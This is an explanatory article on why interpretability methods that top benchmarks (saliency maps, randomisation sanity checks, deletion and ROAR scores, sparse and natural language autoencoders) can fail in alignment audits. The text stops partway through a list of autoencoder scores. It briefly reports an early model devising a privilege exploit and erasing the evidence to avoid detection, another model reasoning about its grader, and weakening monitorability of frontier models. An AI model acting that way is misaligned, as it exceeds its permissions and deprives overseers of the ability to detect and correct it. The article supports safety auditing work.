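# Why interpretability methods that win benchmarks can fail at finding safety problems in AI models

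## Interpretability methods, benchmark scores and alignment audits

Interpretability research tries to explain why neural networks behave as they do. A network turns an input, such as a photograph or a paragraph, into an output by passing numbers through many layers of simple arithmetic. Training sets the constants in that arithmetic, called weights, and a large language model has billions of them. The numbers the network computes between input and output are its activations. Anyone with a copy of the model can read its weights and activations, but these numbers explain very little about its behavior on their own.

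An interpretability method uses a model's internals or responses to produce a claim about what drives the model's behaviour. The claim may be a picture with some pixels highlighted, a list of labelled features, or a sentence such as "the model suspects that this is a test". Researchers rank these methods with benchmarks, which are standard tests that give each method a score. Choosing the top-ranked method to check an AI model for safety problems often works badly. Many methods that score well do no better than simple alternatives when people use them to find a fault or a hidden behaviour.

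### The main families of method

Feature attribution scores how important each feature of an input, such as a pixel, a word or a column in a table, is to one prediction. For images, the scores make a heatmap called a saliency map. These scores have no agreed right answer to match. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* that the problem has one unknown per feature but only one prediction to divide among them, so infinitely many solutions fit. Designers therefore add conditions that good scores should meet, and different conditions lead to different methods.

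Five of these methods come up often. The plain gradient measures how fast the output changes when each feature changes by a tiny amount. Gradient times input multiplies that rate by the feature's value. SmoothGrad averages the gradient maps from many noisy copies of the input, which removes some of the speckle that gradients tend to produce. Integrated Gradients needs a reference input that stands for "nothing here", often an all-black image. It averages the gradient along a straight line from the reference to the real input, then multiplies each feature's average by the difference between its real and reference values. (The literature calls the reference input a "baseline", a word that has another meaning in evaluation.) Guided Backpropagation changes the gradient calculation at ReLUs, units in many networks that pass positive numbers on and turn negative ones into zero. It works backwards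 from the output and, at each ReLU, sets the gradient to zero if either the ReLU's input or the gradient itself is negative.

Other methods work on activations, and auditors of language models mostly use these. A linear probe is a small classifier trained on activations. For example, a researcher might collect activations from true and false statements, then fit a weighted sum that separates the two groups. This only works for something the researcher already knows to look for, and a successful probe shows that the information is present but not that the model acts on it. The logit lens needs no training. The last step of a language model converts its final activations into a score for every possible next word. The logit lens applies the same conversion to activations from earlier layers, which gives a rough idea of the model's leading prediction at each layer.

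A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network trained to represent a model's activations using a few features from a large dictionary. People or other language models then label each feature by looking at the text that activates it. Newer tools describe activations in words without a dictionary. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* calls these tools activation verbalizers. One example is an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations.

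A natural language autoencoder (NLA) has two parts (Bazzani and Mossing, *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, 2026). A verbalizer turns an activation into a passage of text, and a reconstructor tries to recover the activation from that text alone. Training adjusts both to bring the recovered activation close to the original. The verbalizer starts as a copy of the model under study and takes the activation in place of the numerical code for a word. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) notes that an NLA uses ordinary English from the start, whereas a sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns its own vocabulary, which somebody must label afterwards.

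### A two-feature example

It doesn't take a large network to make two attribution methods disagree. Take a model with two input features:

*f* = 2*x*₁ + *x*₂

At the input (1, 3) the output is 5. The gradient is (2, 1), because a small increase in *x*₁ raises the output by twice that increase, while a small increase in *x*₂ raises it by the same amount. Gradient times input is (2 × 1, 1 × 3), or (2, 3). So *x*₁ matters more than *x*₂ according to the gradient, but less according to gradient times input.

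Both calculations are correct, and the model is fully known. The gradient measures the effect of a small change to an input. In a model this simple, gradient times input measures the effect of removing an input, so setting *x*₁ to zero lowers the output by 2 and setting *x*₂ to zero lowers it by 3. Each of the other three methods gives the same scores as one of these two. SmoothGrad averages gradients, and the gradient here is the same everywhere, so it gives (2, 1). Guided Backpropagation also gives (2, 1) because the model has no ReLUs. Integrated Gradients with a reference input of (0, 0) gives (2, 3), and those scores add up to the full output of 5, a property known as completeness.

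But the user chooses the reference input. Moving it to (0, 2) changes the Integrated Gradients scores to (2, 1), which reverses the ranking. The scores now add up to 3, the difference between the model's outputs for the input and the new reference, so completeness still holds. Completeness is therefore compatible with either ranking and doesn't guarantee a correct one.

*Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) gives a financial example of this. A model predicts someone's capital in ten years as 1.05 times a first investment plus 10 times a second. The person has put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second. The gradient is the right measure for deciding where to put the next dollar, and it is almost ten times larger for the second investment. To explain where the predicted total comes from,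 the right measure is gradient times input, which attributes $105,000 to the first investment and $10,000 to the second.

The terms for this distinction are inconsistent. Ancona and colleagues call the gradient a "local" attribution and gradient times input a "global" one. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) reverses the two labels for linear models. A reader who sees either label on a tool should check which calculation it refers to.

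### What auditors want from these methods

In an alignment audit, a person or an AI agent investigates a model for hidden or unintended aims and behaviours. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), which presents a collection of models with planted behaviours for testing audit tools, treats such audits as a core problem for AI safety. *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, distinguishes auditing models before deployment from monitoring them during use and investigating incidents afterwards. Audits are difficult because the auditor usually doesn't know what problem to look for, or whether there is one.

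The obvious way to start an audit is to talk to the model. Black-box methods use only a model's inputs and outputs, including any reasoning it writes before answering. White-box methods also use its weights, gradients or activations. Black-box methods require few resources and find many problems, but they depend on the model showing the relevant behaviour, or writing down the relevant reasoning, while the auditor is looking.

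That dependence is becoming a bigger problem. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, AISI's technical report of December 2026, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found that many of the properties that let overseers catch a misbehaving model are weakening, some of them faster than AISI had anticipated. For example, frontier models (the most capable ones) increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. In AISI's tests, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, and it wrote down no working, so an auditor reading the transcript would see only the question and the answer. The earlier models AISI tested could solve only problems that would take about 6 minutes, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings.

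Developers already use tools that read activations. Bazzani and Mossing say that NLAs are common in audits before deployment, and they mention two cases from the AI company Anthropic. In one, NLAs helped the researchers training Claude Opus 4.8 spot moments when the model seemed to be reasoning about a grader, although neither the prompt nor its output mentioned grading. In the other, an early version of Claude Mythos Preview devised an exploit that gave it extra privileges on a computer system, then removed the evidence. The NLA's description of its activations called the cleanup an attempt to avoid detection.

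Auditors hope for findings like these, but the findings are hard to check because a trained model generates the NLA descriptions, which often contain invented details.

### Four conditions for a useful tool

To help an auditor, a tool's output must reflect the model, tell the auditor something not already known, and be understandable to whoever reads it. It must do all this for the models and behaviours that matter. A tool that fails any one of these four conditions is useless, however well it does on the others.

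Wang and colleagues call an explanation faithful if it reflects the model. They describe an image classifier that mistakes a husky for a wolf because there is snow in the background. Guided Backpropagation can still highlight the husky, because the method partly reproduces whatever is in the picture. The resulting map looks sensible and would pass a common benchmark that checks whether its brightest point falls on the animal. An auditor would then believe that the classifier had relied on the dog, when it had relied on the snow.

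A faithful output can still be redundant if plain questioning gives the same information. Bazzani and Mossing tested for this on Qwen3-8B, a small open language model. They asked it to identify the native language of an essay's writer, the age group of a blogger and the historical period of a book, with 32 phrasings of the request. For almost every phrasing, Qwen answered more accurately from NLA descriptions of its own activations than from the text, so the descriptions provided information that plain questioning missed. Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, was far more accurate from the text alone, which leaves much less for an NLA to add.

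Understanding is harder to measure, because people readily accept explanations that match their expectations. Ancona and colleagues warn that judging attribution maps by eye favours those that fit the viewer's intuitions over those that may be closer to how the network actually works. The viewer's expertise also affects the judgement. Wang and colleagues give the example of a questionnaire about recognising a bullmastiff, an English guard dog. A participant who knows little about dogs may rate an explanation that highlights regions typical of any dog above one that highlights what distinguishes a bullmastiff. With an SAE, the difficulty is often the number of features, since the reader may have to recognise the one that matters in a long list of others that don't.

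A method that works on one model may not work on another. It may succeed on a small image classifier, or on a language model with one crude planted habit, and fail on a frontier model with a problem that nobody planted. Bazzani and Mossing acknowledge this limit in their own tests, which depend on what the audited model can report about itself, when it follows misleading hints and which situations lead it to make things up. When the model changes, some of the tests no longer measure what they were built to measure.

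### Proxy metrics, baselines and uplift

A benchmark usually tests one of these conditions because the downstream task, the job that somebody wants the method for, takes a lot of time and resources to run. A realistic trial of an audit tool needs models with known problems, investigators who don't know what the problems are, and enough repetitions to separate skill from luck. So researchers use a proxy metric, a score that is easy to compute and stands in for usefulness. For SAEs and NLAs, the usual proxy is reconstruction quality, or how closely someone can rebuild the original activation from the tool's output.

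A proxy can track usefulness for a while and then stop. Bazzani and Mossing trained NLAs for 500 iterations and tested them along the way. Over the first 100, all their evaluations improved dramatically. After that, the reconstruction score kept rising but two of the evaluations got worse, which a developer watching only the reconstruction score would have missed. One was the test on the historical period of books. The other measured whether the NLA could name a plausible technique behind a mathematics answer that the model had given with no written working, which is close to the ability that auditors are now short of. Other evaluations kept improving, including one that recovers a secret word from a model trained to conceal it. They suggest that training rewards whatever helps to rebuild the activation, and that over time this can crowd out information an auditor would rather have.

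A raw score also means little without a baseline, the simplest alternative that could do the same job. For an audit tool, that might be plain questioning, a linear classifier, or a handful of similar examples. The same tool can look like a success or a failure depending on which baseline is reported. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested whether natural language autoencoders (NLAs) could detect a form of misalignment by comparing a model with its retrained version. The NLAs beat a black-box baseline but fell short of the best existing methods for comparing models.

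Auditors care most about uplift, which is how much more often an investigator succeeds with the tool than without it. Suppose an investigator finds the hidden behaviour in 40 models out of 100 by conversation alone, and in 45 with a new tool. The uplift is 5 percentage points, even if the tool's output contains the answer for 80 of the models. Uplift can be negative if following false leads takes time that the investigator could have used better by asking ordinary questions.

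It makes sense to run the tests roughly in order of effort, starting with the easiest, since a method that fails early doesn't need the later ones. The first is a null test, or sanity check, which applies the method where there is nothing to find, for instance to a network with random weights, to see whether it still returns a convincing explanation. If the method passes, the next step is to find out what raises its benchmark score, and then to decide what to do when it disagrees with another credible method, as the gradient and gradient times input do above. After that come image models with known faults and a direct comparison with simple baselines. A method that passes all of these is worth the effort of an uplift trial, first on models with planted behaviours and then on targets more like those in a real audit. The final step tests the benchmarks themselves, by checking whether high scores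 predict success on problems that nobody planted.

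## Testing whether a saliency map depends on the model

An auditor uses a saliency map to learn what a particular model relied on. If a model that had learned something else, or nothing, would produce the same map, the map can't help anyone find a fault in the audited model. An auditor can run a null test for this with little more than a copy of the model and a random number generator.

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues introduced the standard version of this check in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They randomized a network's trained weights, or trained a network on shuffled labels, and tested whether the saliency maps changed.

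### Randomising the weights

For photographs, they mainly used Inception v3, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures. They also used small networks trained on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion MNIST (small pictures of clothes). For each image, they computed a saliency map, replaced some or all of the network's weights with random numbers, and computed the map again.

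Full randomisation replaces every weight with a random value, which leaves an untrained network with the same architecture. Cascading randomisation reaches the same state gradually, randomising one layer after another from the top layer, next to the output, down to the input, and keeping each layer random as it goes. This took 17 steps for Inception v3. A separate experiment randomised one layer at a time and left the others as trained, to find out which layers a method responds to.

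Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps before and after with several measures of similarity:

- Spearman rank correlation sorts the pixels of each map by score and checks whether the two orders agree. It is 1 for the same order, 0 for unrelated orders and −1 for reversed ones. They computed it once with the signs of the scores and once without. The sign matters because a positive score marks evidence for the model's answer and a negative score marks evidence against it.
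- The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares two pictures patch by patch, on average brightness, contrast and pattern.
- The last measure describes each map by a histogram of gradients, which counts the directions in which brightness changes in each small block, and then correlates the two descriptions. ("Gradient" here refers to brightness across the picture and has nothing to do with the model's gradient.)

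To calibrate the measures, they compared random noise with real gradient maps for 50 ImageNet images. Every measure was within 0.002 of zero, so a clearly positive value means that two maps have something in common.

The plain gradient and GradCAM, a method that highlights coarse regions using the activations of the last convolutional layer, both passed. Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, which multiplies the GradCAM map by the Guided Backpropagation map, failed because their maps hardly changed at any stage. In one example, a related network, Inception v4, estimated children's ages from X-rays of their bones. The Guided Backpropagation map for the trained network was virtually indistinguishable from the map for a network with random weights.

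Integrated Gradients and gradient times input gave mixed results. The outline of a bird stayed visible after several blocks of Inception v3 had been randomized, and similarity measures that ignore sign stayed high. With signs included, the rank correlation dropped to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. The outline survived because both methods multiply by the input. The background of an MNIST digit is zero, so the product there is zero whatever the gradient is, and the digit stands out. Adebayo and colleagues got similar pictures by multiplying images by random numbers instead of a gradient.

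### Randomising the labels

In their other test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels, so that a picture of a 3 might be labelled 8, and trained new networks on them. A network can fit such data only by memorising it. The networks reached more than 95% accuracy on the shuffled training set but did no better than guessing on new images. The team then compared these networks' saliency maps with those of networks trained on the true labels. If a map for a CT scan, for example, looks the same when the network is trained on randomly assigned diagnoses, it wasn't explaining the link between scan and diagnosis.

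The gradient, SmoothGrad and GradCAM maps changed substantially. The Guided Backpropagation maps changed too, but they still gave positive scores to most of the digit, so they would have looked reasonable to someone who saw only one of them. The Integrated Gradients and gradient-times-input maps changed mostly in sign and still clearly showed the shape of the digit, so an analyst could easily have mistaken them for maps of a properly trained network.

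This test needs a second round of training, which takes little compute for a digit classifier but is usually infeasible for a large language model. Weight randomisation is therefore the version most auditors could run.

### Why an edge detector can look like a good explanation

An edge detector marks places in an image where brightness changes sharply, using no model and no training data. Given a photograph of a bird, it draws the bird's outline, and a viewer who knows that the classifier labelled the photograph "bird" will tend to see that outline as the reason. Adebayo and colleagues found that Guided Backpropagation and its variants, which had also failed the randomisation tests, produced the saliency maps that most resembled an edge detector's output.

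They used a tiny network to show where the edges come from. It slides one 3×3 filter over the image, applies a ReLU at every position and adds up the results. The gradient at a pixel is then

gradient at pixel (*i*, *j*) = Σ *a* · *w*

where the sum runs over the nine filter positions that include the pixel, *w* is the filter weight that falls on the pixel at that position, and *a* is 1 if the ReLU there is active and 0 if not. In a flat region, such as clear sky, the nine ReLUs are all active or all inactive, so every pixel gets the same value. Near an edge some are active and some aren't, and the value changes. The map therefore shows edges even if the filter is random. Adebayo and colleagues suggest that something similar may happen in deeper networks, but they don't prove it.

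### How Guided Backpropagation ignores the upper layers

Guided Backpropagation also sets negative gradients to zero, which makes its maps look like the image even after the network's upper layers are randomised. A ReLU in the lowest layer is active when its filter matches the patch of image underneath, so each active filter looks at least slightly like the patch. The map for that patch is a sum of the active filters, each multiplied by a number from the layers above. In an ordinary gradient, some of these multipliers are positive and others negative, so much of the resemblance cancels out. Guided Backpropagation removes the negative ones, so the resemblances add up and the sum looks like the patch. Randomising the upper layers changes the size of the multipliers but can't make any of them negative.

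In *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) analyzed Guided Backpropagation mathematically, first for a random three-layer network and then for more realistic ones. They concluded that its maps are so easy to read because the method partly recovers the input image.

Several related methods also ignore the upper layers. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, tested eight methods that replace the gradient with a modified signal, and only one of them, DeepLIFT, responded properly to the later layers. Some of the others, including a common form of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), multiply the signal at each layer by a matrix with no negative entries. Repeated multiplication of this kind pushes all signals towards the same direction. As a small example, take a matrix with rows (2, 1) and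 (1, 2), and start with two signals that have nothing in common:

(1, 0) → (2, 1) → (5, 4) → (14, 13)

(0, 1) → (1, 2) → (4, 5) → (13, 14)

After three layers the two signals differ only by a slight tilt. In a deep network the difference can become too small to see, and the final layer, which determines the network's answer, can change only the overall scale of the map. Sixt and colleagues applied this form of LRP to a photograph of a Persian cat and a spaniel, and the maps explaining "cat" and "dog" were practically identical. DeepLIFT avoids this problem because it lets positive and negative contributions affect each other, and it failed like the other methods when Sixt and colleagues removed that interaction.

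They also found a bug in the 2018 code that kept the Guided Backpropagation maps identical even when the early layers were random, which exaggerated the failure. In their own runs, the maps still stayed the same after they randomised the last layer, so the narrower finding held up. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) still treats this insensitivity as a key challenge for such methods.

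### Does the result depend on the task?

The 2018 tests are based on the assumption that a good method gives different maps for a trained network and a random one. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that on some tasks a good method should give similar maps. An MNIST image contains one digit on an empty background, so a trained network and a random network both respond to the digit. The two maps may be similar because both are correct. ImageNet photographs often have a single centred object, so they could have the same problem.

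So they built tasks on which the two networks ought to differ. In the simplest, they deleted the bottom half of some MNIST digits and trained a network to tell which images were incomplete. For an intact digit, this network's Guided Backpropagation map looked clearly different from the random network's. In another task, they added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each digit, then trained one network to identify the addition and a second to identify the digit. Both reached 99% accuracy, and each network's maps highlighted the object it was trained to identify. They also put pairs of small ImageNet pictures side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, where only the espresso determined the label. The trained network's map covered the espresso, while the random network's covered both. Guided Backpropagation and the plain gradient did equally well in all the tasks.

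These results, which rest on looking at example maps, show that Guided Backpropagation can respond to what a model has learned, but not that it responds to the upper layers. Yona and Greenfeld chose tasks that would make the early layers of a trained network differ from those of a random one, and Guided Backpropagation could always detect changes in those layers. They also accept that on ordinary digits it gives nearly the same map for the trained and random networks. Someone looking at one of those maps learns nothing about the training, whether the cause is the method or the task.

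They conclude that if both methods pass once the task is suitable, the test may be too weak to help choose between them.

### Disputes over similarity and layer order

Low similarity counts as success in these tests, and there are easy ways to get it. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, showed that random noise gets an excellent score. One of the factors in SSIM is

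(2σ<sub>AB</sub> + *C*) / (σ<sub>A</sub>² + σ<sub>B</sub>² + *C*)

Here σ<sub>AB</sub> measures how much the two maps vary together within a patch, σ<sub>A</sub>² and σ<sub>B</sub>² measure how much each map varies, and *C* is a small constant. Two maps of unrelated noise have a σ<sub>AB</sub> of about zero, so the factor is also close to zero. Gradients in deep ReLU networks closely resemble noise, so part of the plain gradient's good result in 2018 may come from its noisiness.

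Binder and colleagues compared the randomisation scores with results from another test on 1,000 ImageNet images, in which they blurred the patches that a map scored highest and measured how far the model's prediction fell. Guided Backpropagation and several versions of LRP did much better on this test than the gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients, which nearly reverses the ranking from weight randomisation. Blurring is also flawed, because it gives the model images unlike those it trained on, but it tests the trained model, whereas top-down randomisation tests a network with randomised weights that nobody would deploy.

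They also objected to randomising the upper layers first. If the lower layers of a network don't respond to the surface of a lake, the layers above can't use the lake, whatever their weights. A faithful map should therefore leave the lake blank both before and after the upper layers are randomised. Strong activations also tend to keep their influence after randomisation. If two equally large groups of activations feed into a unit with random weights, and one group is at least ten times as strong as the other, the weaker group has at most about a 3% chance of contributing more, by their formula. Some networks, such as ResNet-34, also have skip connections, which copy a signal past a layer unchanged. Randomising a single layer of ResNet-34 left its scores for ImageNet's 1,000 classes strongly correlated with the originals, and a faithful map should change little when the model has barely changed.

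Binder and colleagues still accept that saliency maps should depend on the model's weights. They advise using the test only as a yes-or-no check and never to rank the methods that pass.

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to repair the test instead. One version averages the maps for 50 slightly noisy copies of each image before comparing them, which removes much of the speckle. The gradient-based methods then looked considerably worse, while Guided Backpropagation hardly moved. A second version drops similarity altogether. It randomises the whole network and measures how much more complex the map becomes:

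score = (complexity after − complexity before) / complexity before

Complexity here is the entropy of the map's scores. It is low when most pixels have similar scores and high when the scores are spread evenly over many values. Guided Backpropagation ranked above the gradient and SmoothGrad on this measure, the opposite of the 2018 order. A method that assigned scores at random usually ranked near the bottom, as it should, but GradCAM, SmoothGrad or a version of LRP ranked slightly below it in some settings.

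The repaired tests aren't very reliable either. Hedström and colleagues checked whether each version's results stayed stable under tiny disturbances and changed under large ones. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the original test scored between 0.52 and 0.69, and neither repaired version scored above 0.74.

All the methods tested, including Guided Backpropagation, changed to some degree when the whole network was randomised, so they all passed the yes-or-no check. This is consistent with Guided Backpropagation's earlier failures, because full randomisation changes the lower layers, which it responds to, while the first steps of a top-down cascade change only the upper layers, which it does not respond to. The claim that Guided Backpropagation fails the sanity check is therefore true for the upper layers but too strong as a general statement.

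### Other kinds of model

Researchers have applied the tests in other settings, and the results again vary by model. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applies them to networks that locate and name objects in a picture, and reports that explanations for one such network, EfficientDet-D0, pass. Binder and colleagues cite work by Kokhlikyan and colleagues on image and text classifiers, in which the same attribution method could perform very differently when the model and task changed. A published report that a method passed on one classifier is therefore weak evidence that it would pass on the model being audited.

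The test has also become a routine step for new methods. *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025) randomizes the model's layers from the top down, from the bottom up and one at a time, and finds that the structure of its maps disappears as soon as the first layer is randomized. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025), which deals with satellite and aerial images, uses Hedström and colleagues' complexity version. It also checks whether the map for the correct class differs from the map for another class, which would catch the cat-and-dog failure.

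### Testing a finding against random networks

The same check works on explanations other than saliency maps. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and ran a standard analysis. The analysis compared many small brain regions with the photographs without correcting for the number of comparisons, and it found regions that seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures.

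*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has the same problem and proposes a formal test for it. First choose a number that measures how well an explanation fits, such as the accuracy of a probe. Compute it for the real network. Then make *B* randomised versions of the network, run the same method on each, and compute

*p* = (1 + number of random versions that score at least as well) / (*B* + 1)

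If 3 of 100 random versions match the real network, *p* is 4/101, or about 0.04. Twenty random versions are enough to get below the usual threshold of 0.05 if none of them matches. The versions can be only partly random. Keeping the numerical codes for words and randomising the layers above them tests whether those layers add anything. Shuffling the labels tests whether a result depends on the true labels.

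The paper's demonstration used BERT, an older language model, with all its weights random, so the network had learned nothing. The analysis ran 300 sentences from film reviews through the model, split the activations at each layer into their main directions of variation, and correlated each direction with the review's sentiment (positive or negative). Some of the correlations were still significant at the 0.05 level. A linear probe on the same activations also predicted sentiment better than chance.

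A correction for multiple comparisons removes weak correlations that arose by chance. At a significance threshold of 0.05, 1,000 comparisons where no real effect exists will produce about 50 false findings. The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of comparisons, which lowers it to 0.00005 here.

The correction doesn't help when a result is far better than chance but no better than the same method gets from a random network. This happens because random layers scramble their input without erasing it, so a probe can still learn from the words themselves. The paper reports three experiments of this kind, each with 100 random versions:

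| What the probe predicts | Compared with a simple baseline | Compared with random networks |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a film review is positive (BERT) | Every layer does much better than guessing | No layer is significantly better, though later layers show an upward trend |
| Parts of speech (BERT) | Accuracy peaks in the middle layers | Only the middle layers are significantly better, by a much smaller margin |
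| Latitude and longitude of named places (Pythia-160M) | Even the word codes do much better than guessing | The final layers are clearly better |

A researcher who compared the first probe only with guessing could have reported that BERT represents sentiment at every layer. The test against random networks removes the evidence for that claim, though it doesn't prove the claim false. In the third experiment, the random versions kept the trained word codes, which accounted for about 45% of the variation in location. After the codes passed through random layers, the figure fell to about 38%. The trained layers did better than that, so they contribute something themselves.

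Tests like these have also shown that SAEs can find apparently meaningful features in random networks. But the paper calls removing such artefacts a low bar. The larger problem, according to the paper, is that several incompatible explanations can fit one trained network equally well, and a comparison with random networks can't distinguish between them.

### What a pass means

Passing means only that the method's output depends on the weights, not that the output is correct. For example, a program could use a network's weights to seed a random number generator and paint the resulting numbers over the image. Changing one weight would change the whole picture, so the program would pass every weight randomisation test from 2018 while explaining nothing. A method that passes may also not be useful, since even an accurate map may show the auditor only what a glance at the input would have shown.

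Failing the test is more informative than passing it, as long as the auditor keeps track of which layers were randomized and which images the test used. A failure means the maps for those images would have looked the same without what those layers had learned, so the maps can't be evidence about what the layers learned.

A completely random network may also be too easy a comparison for an alignment audit. If the worry is that the last stage of training gave a model a hidden aim, a better comparison is a copy saved before that stage. A tool that gives the same output for both copies hasn't detected the aim, even if its output for a random network is clearly different.

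## Finding out what a benchmark score rewards

Benchmark scores should show which of the methods that pass a null test also describe the model well. But a method can often raise its score without describing the model any better, because the score also depends on how the benchmark's designers built the test. Researchers have found this problem in the standard scores for both feature attribution and SAEs, usually by running the benchmark on something that can't contain the right answer and checking how well it scores.

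### Deletion and insertion

Deletion tests a ranking of features by removing them from the input, highest-ranked first, and recording the model's output after each removal. The deletion score is the sum of those outputs. A good ranking should make the output fall early, so a lower score is better. Insertion starts with every feature removed and restores them in the same order, so a higher score is better.

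A network needs a number for every input, so "removing" a feature means replacing its value with another one. For photographs, the replacement might be black, the average colour, a blur or random noise. The earlier model, *f* = 2*x*₁ + *x*₂, outputs 5 at the input (1, 3). The table compares replacing its features with 0 and replacing them with their values at the reference point (0, 3).

| Replacement values | Removed first | Output after one removal | Output after both | Deletion score |
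|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | *x*₁ | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| (0, 0) | *x*₂ | 2 | 0 | **2** |
| (0, 3) | *x*₁ | 3 | 3 | **6** |
| (0, 3) | *x*₂ | 5 | 3 | 8 |

When zeros replace the removed features, the better ranking puts *x*₂ first, so gradient times input, which scores the features (2, 3), beats the plain gradient, which scores them (2, 1). When the replacement is (0, 3), removing *x*₂ changes nothing, because its value was already 3, and the plain gradient wins. The insertion result also reverses, with the ranking that puts *x*₂ first winning by 8 to 7 with zeros and losing by 8 to 10 with (0, 3). Both replacements are defensible. If *x*₂ is nearly always 3, for example, it makes sense to say that it contributed nothing unusual here. But whoever chooses the benchmark's replacement also determines which method wins.

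Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Baseline*, proved a general version of this for linear models. With zeros, the best deletion score goes to methods that rank features by weight times value, which include gradient times input and Integrated Gradients with a zero reference. With added random noise, the feature's value drops out and only the weights matter, as in the plain gradient. (The noise in their proof is never negative, so it raises the output wherever a weight is positive, and strictly speaking the lowest score goes to the gradient's ranking in reverse.)

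Picard and colleagues also tested more than 15 attribution methods on ResNet50, an ImageNet classifier, with 11 kinds of replacement. The deletion rankings changed a lot from one replacement to another. The insertion rankings were much more stable, but for a bad reason. Insertion starts from an image that is all replacement and unlike anything in the training data. They measured how unusual each partly restored image was for the network and found that about 80% of the insertion score came from highly unusual images. A method therefore scores well by making the image look normal again in as few steps as possible, whatever the replacement was. Most of the deletion score, by contrast, came from fairly normal images.

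A better replacement would remove information and still leave a normal-looking image, but the usual ones do one at the expense of the other. Filling the gap with a generative model doesn't solve this. For the husky classifier, which relied on snow, the model would replace the snow with more snow. Picard and colleagues instead generated a separate image for each network, designed to bring the activations entering the network's last layer to zero. This gave a better trade-off, but the score still depends on how someone designed the replacement.

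### Removing features and retraining

A classifier's accuracy can fall after pixels are removed either because the pixels carried information it needed or because the damaged image is too unlike the images it was trained on. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) introduced remove-and-retrain (ROAR) to separate these two causes. ROAR replaces the highest-ranked pixels in every training and test image with the average colour, trains a new network from scratch on the damaged images, and measures its accuracy. Because the new network was trained on damaged images, a fall in accuracy should mean that information is missing.

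Replacing a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet pictures cut a trained network's accuracy from about 77% to 0.5%, but a network retrained on such pictures reached 63.5%. Most of the first network's loss in accuracy therefore came from the pictures being unlike its training data, rather than from the lost pixels. Deletion scores computed without retraining partly measure the effect of this unfamiliarity.

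With retraining, the well-known methods did badly. Removing the pixels chosen by the gradient, Integrated Gradients or Guided Backpropagation hurt accuracy less than removing random pixels, on all three datasets and at every level of removal. SmoothGrad was no better, but two of its variants did far better than random. SmoothGrad-Squared squares each noisy gradient map before averaging, and VarGrad takes the variance of the maps instead of their average. Hooker and colleagues noticed that these two tended to remove whole objects, while the others removed pixels scattered over the image, but they left the reason for future work.

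Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, suggest that a ROAR score may depend more on the shape of the removed area than on what that area shows about the model. They removed a random half of each image in a set of bird photographs and retrained the network. It reached 71% accuracy when they removed scattered pixels, but only 28% when they removed a single rectangle. Neither choice used any information about the model, yet ROAR ranks the rectangle far higher because it rewards larger drops in accuracy. A network can fill in scattered gaps from neighbouring pixels, but it can't recover a bird's head that is missing entirely.

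They then blurred the attribution maps before running ROAR. Blurring a map uses neither the image nor the model, so by the data processing inequality it can't add information about the model. Yet it improved the average score in 76 of 81 comparisons on ROAR and 78 of 81 on ROAD, a variant meant to remove some of ROAR's biases. Among the unblurred maps, a measure of smoothness accounted for 82% to 95% of the variation in ROAR accuracy. Smoothness could explain part of the success of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, since they remove solid areas.

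ROAR has a second problem that matters more to an auditor. It trains a new network, so it measures which features help to predict the label from the data, and the audited model may rely on different ones. *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (2022) makes the related point that ROAR measures which variables matter to a model's accuracy, not to any specific prediction. Song and colleagues give an example in which each input is two coin flips and the correct label is the first. If a faulty model uses the second flip instead, an accurate map points to that flip and exposes the fault. But removing the second flip leaves the label easy to predict, so the accurate map gets a poor ROAR score. A map that always points to the first flip gets a perfect score, even though it contains no information about any model.

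### How researchers score sparse autoencoders

SAEs don't need replacement pixels, but their scores have similar problems. An SAE has two halves. The encoder turns an activation vector **x** into a long list of feature values **z**, nearly all of them zero. The decoder stores one direction per feature and adds up the directions of the active features, each multiplied by its value, to give a reconstruction **x̂**. Training minimises the average of

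‖**x** − **x̂**‖² + λ‖**z**‖₁

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second adds up the sizes of the feature values, and λ sets how strongly training pushes them towards zero. Newer designs replace the second term with a direct limit on the number of features used. TopK keeps only the *k* largest values for each input, and BatchTopK applies the limit across a whole batch, so some inputs can use more features than others. The objective doesn't measure whether features are meaningful, but researchers hope that the easiest way to rebuild activations from a few features is to find the ones the model uses.

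Four scores are common:

- **Explained variance** is 1 minus the reconstruction error divided by the error from always predicting the average activation. It is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one no better than the average.
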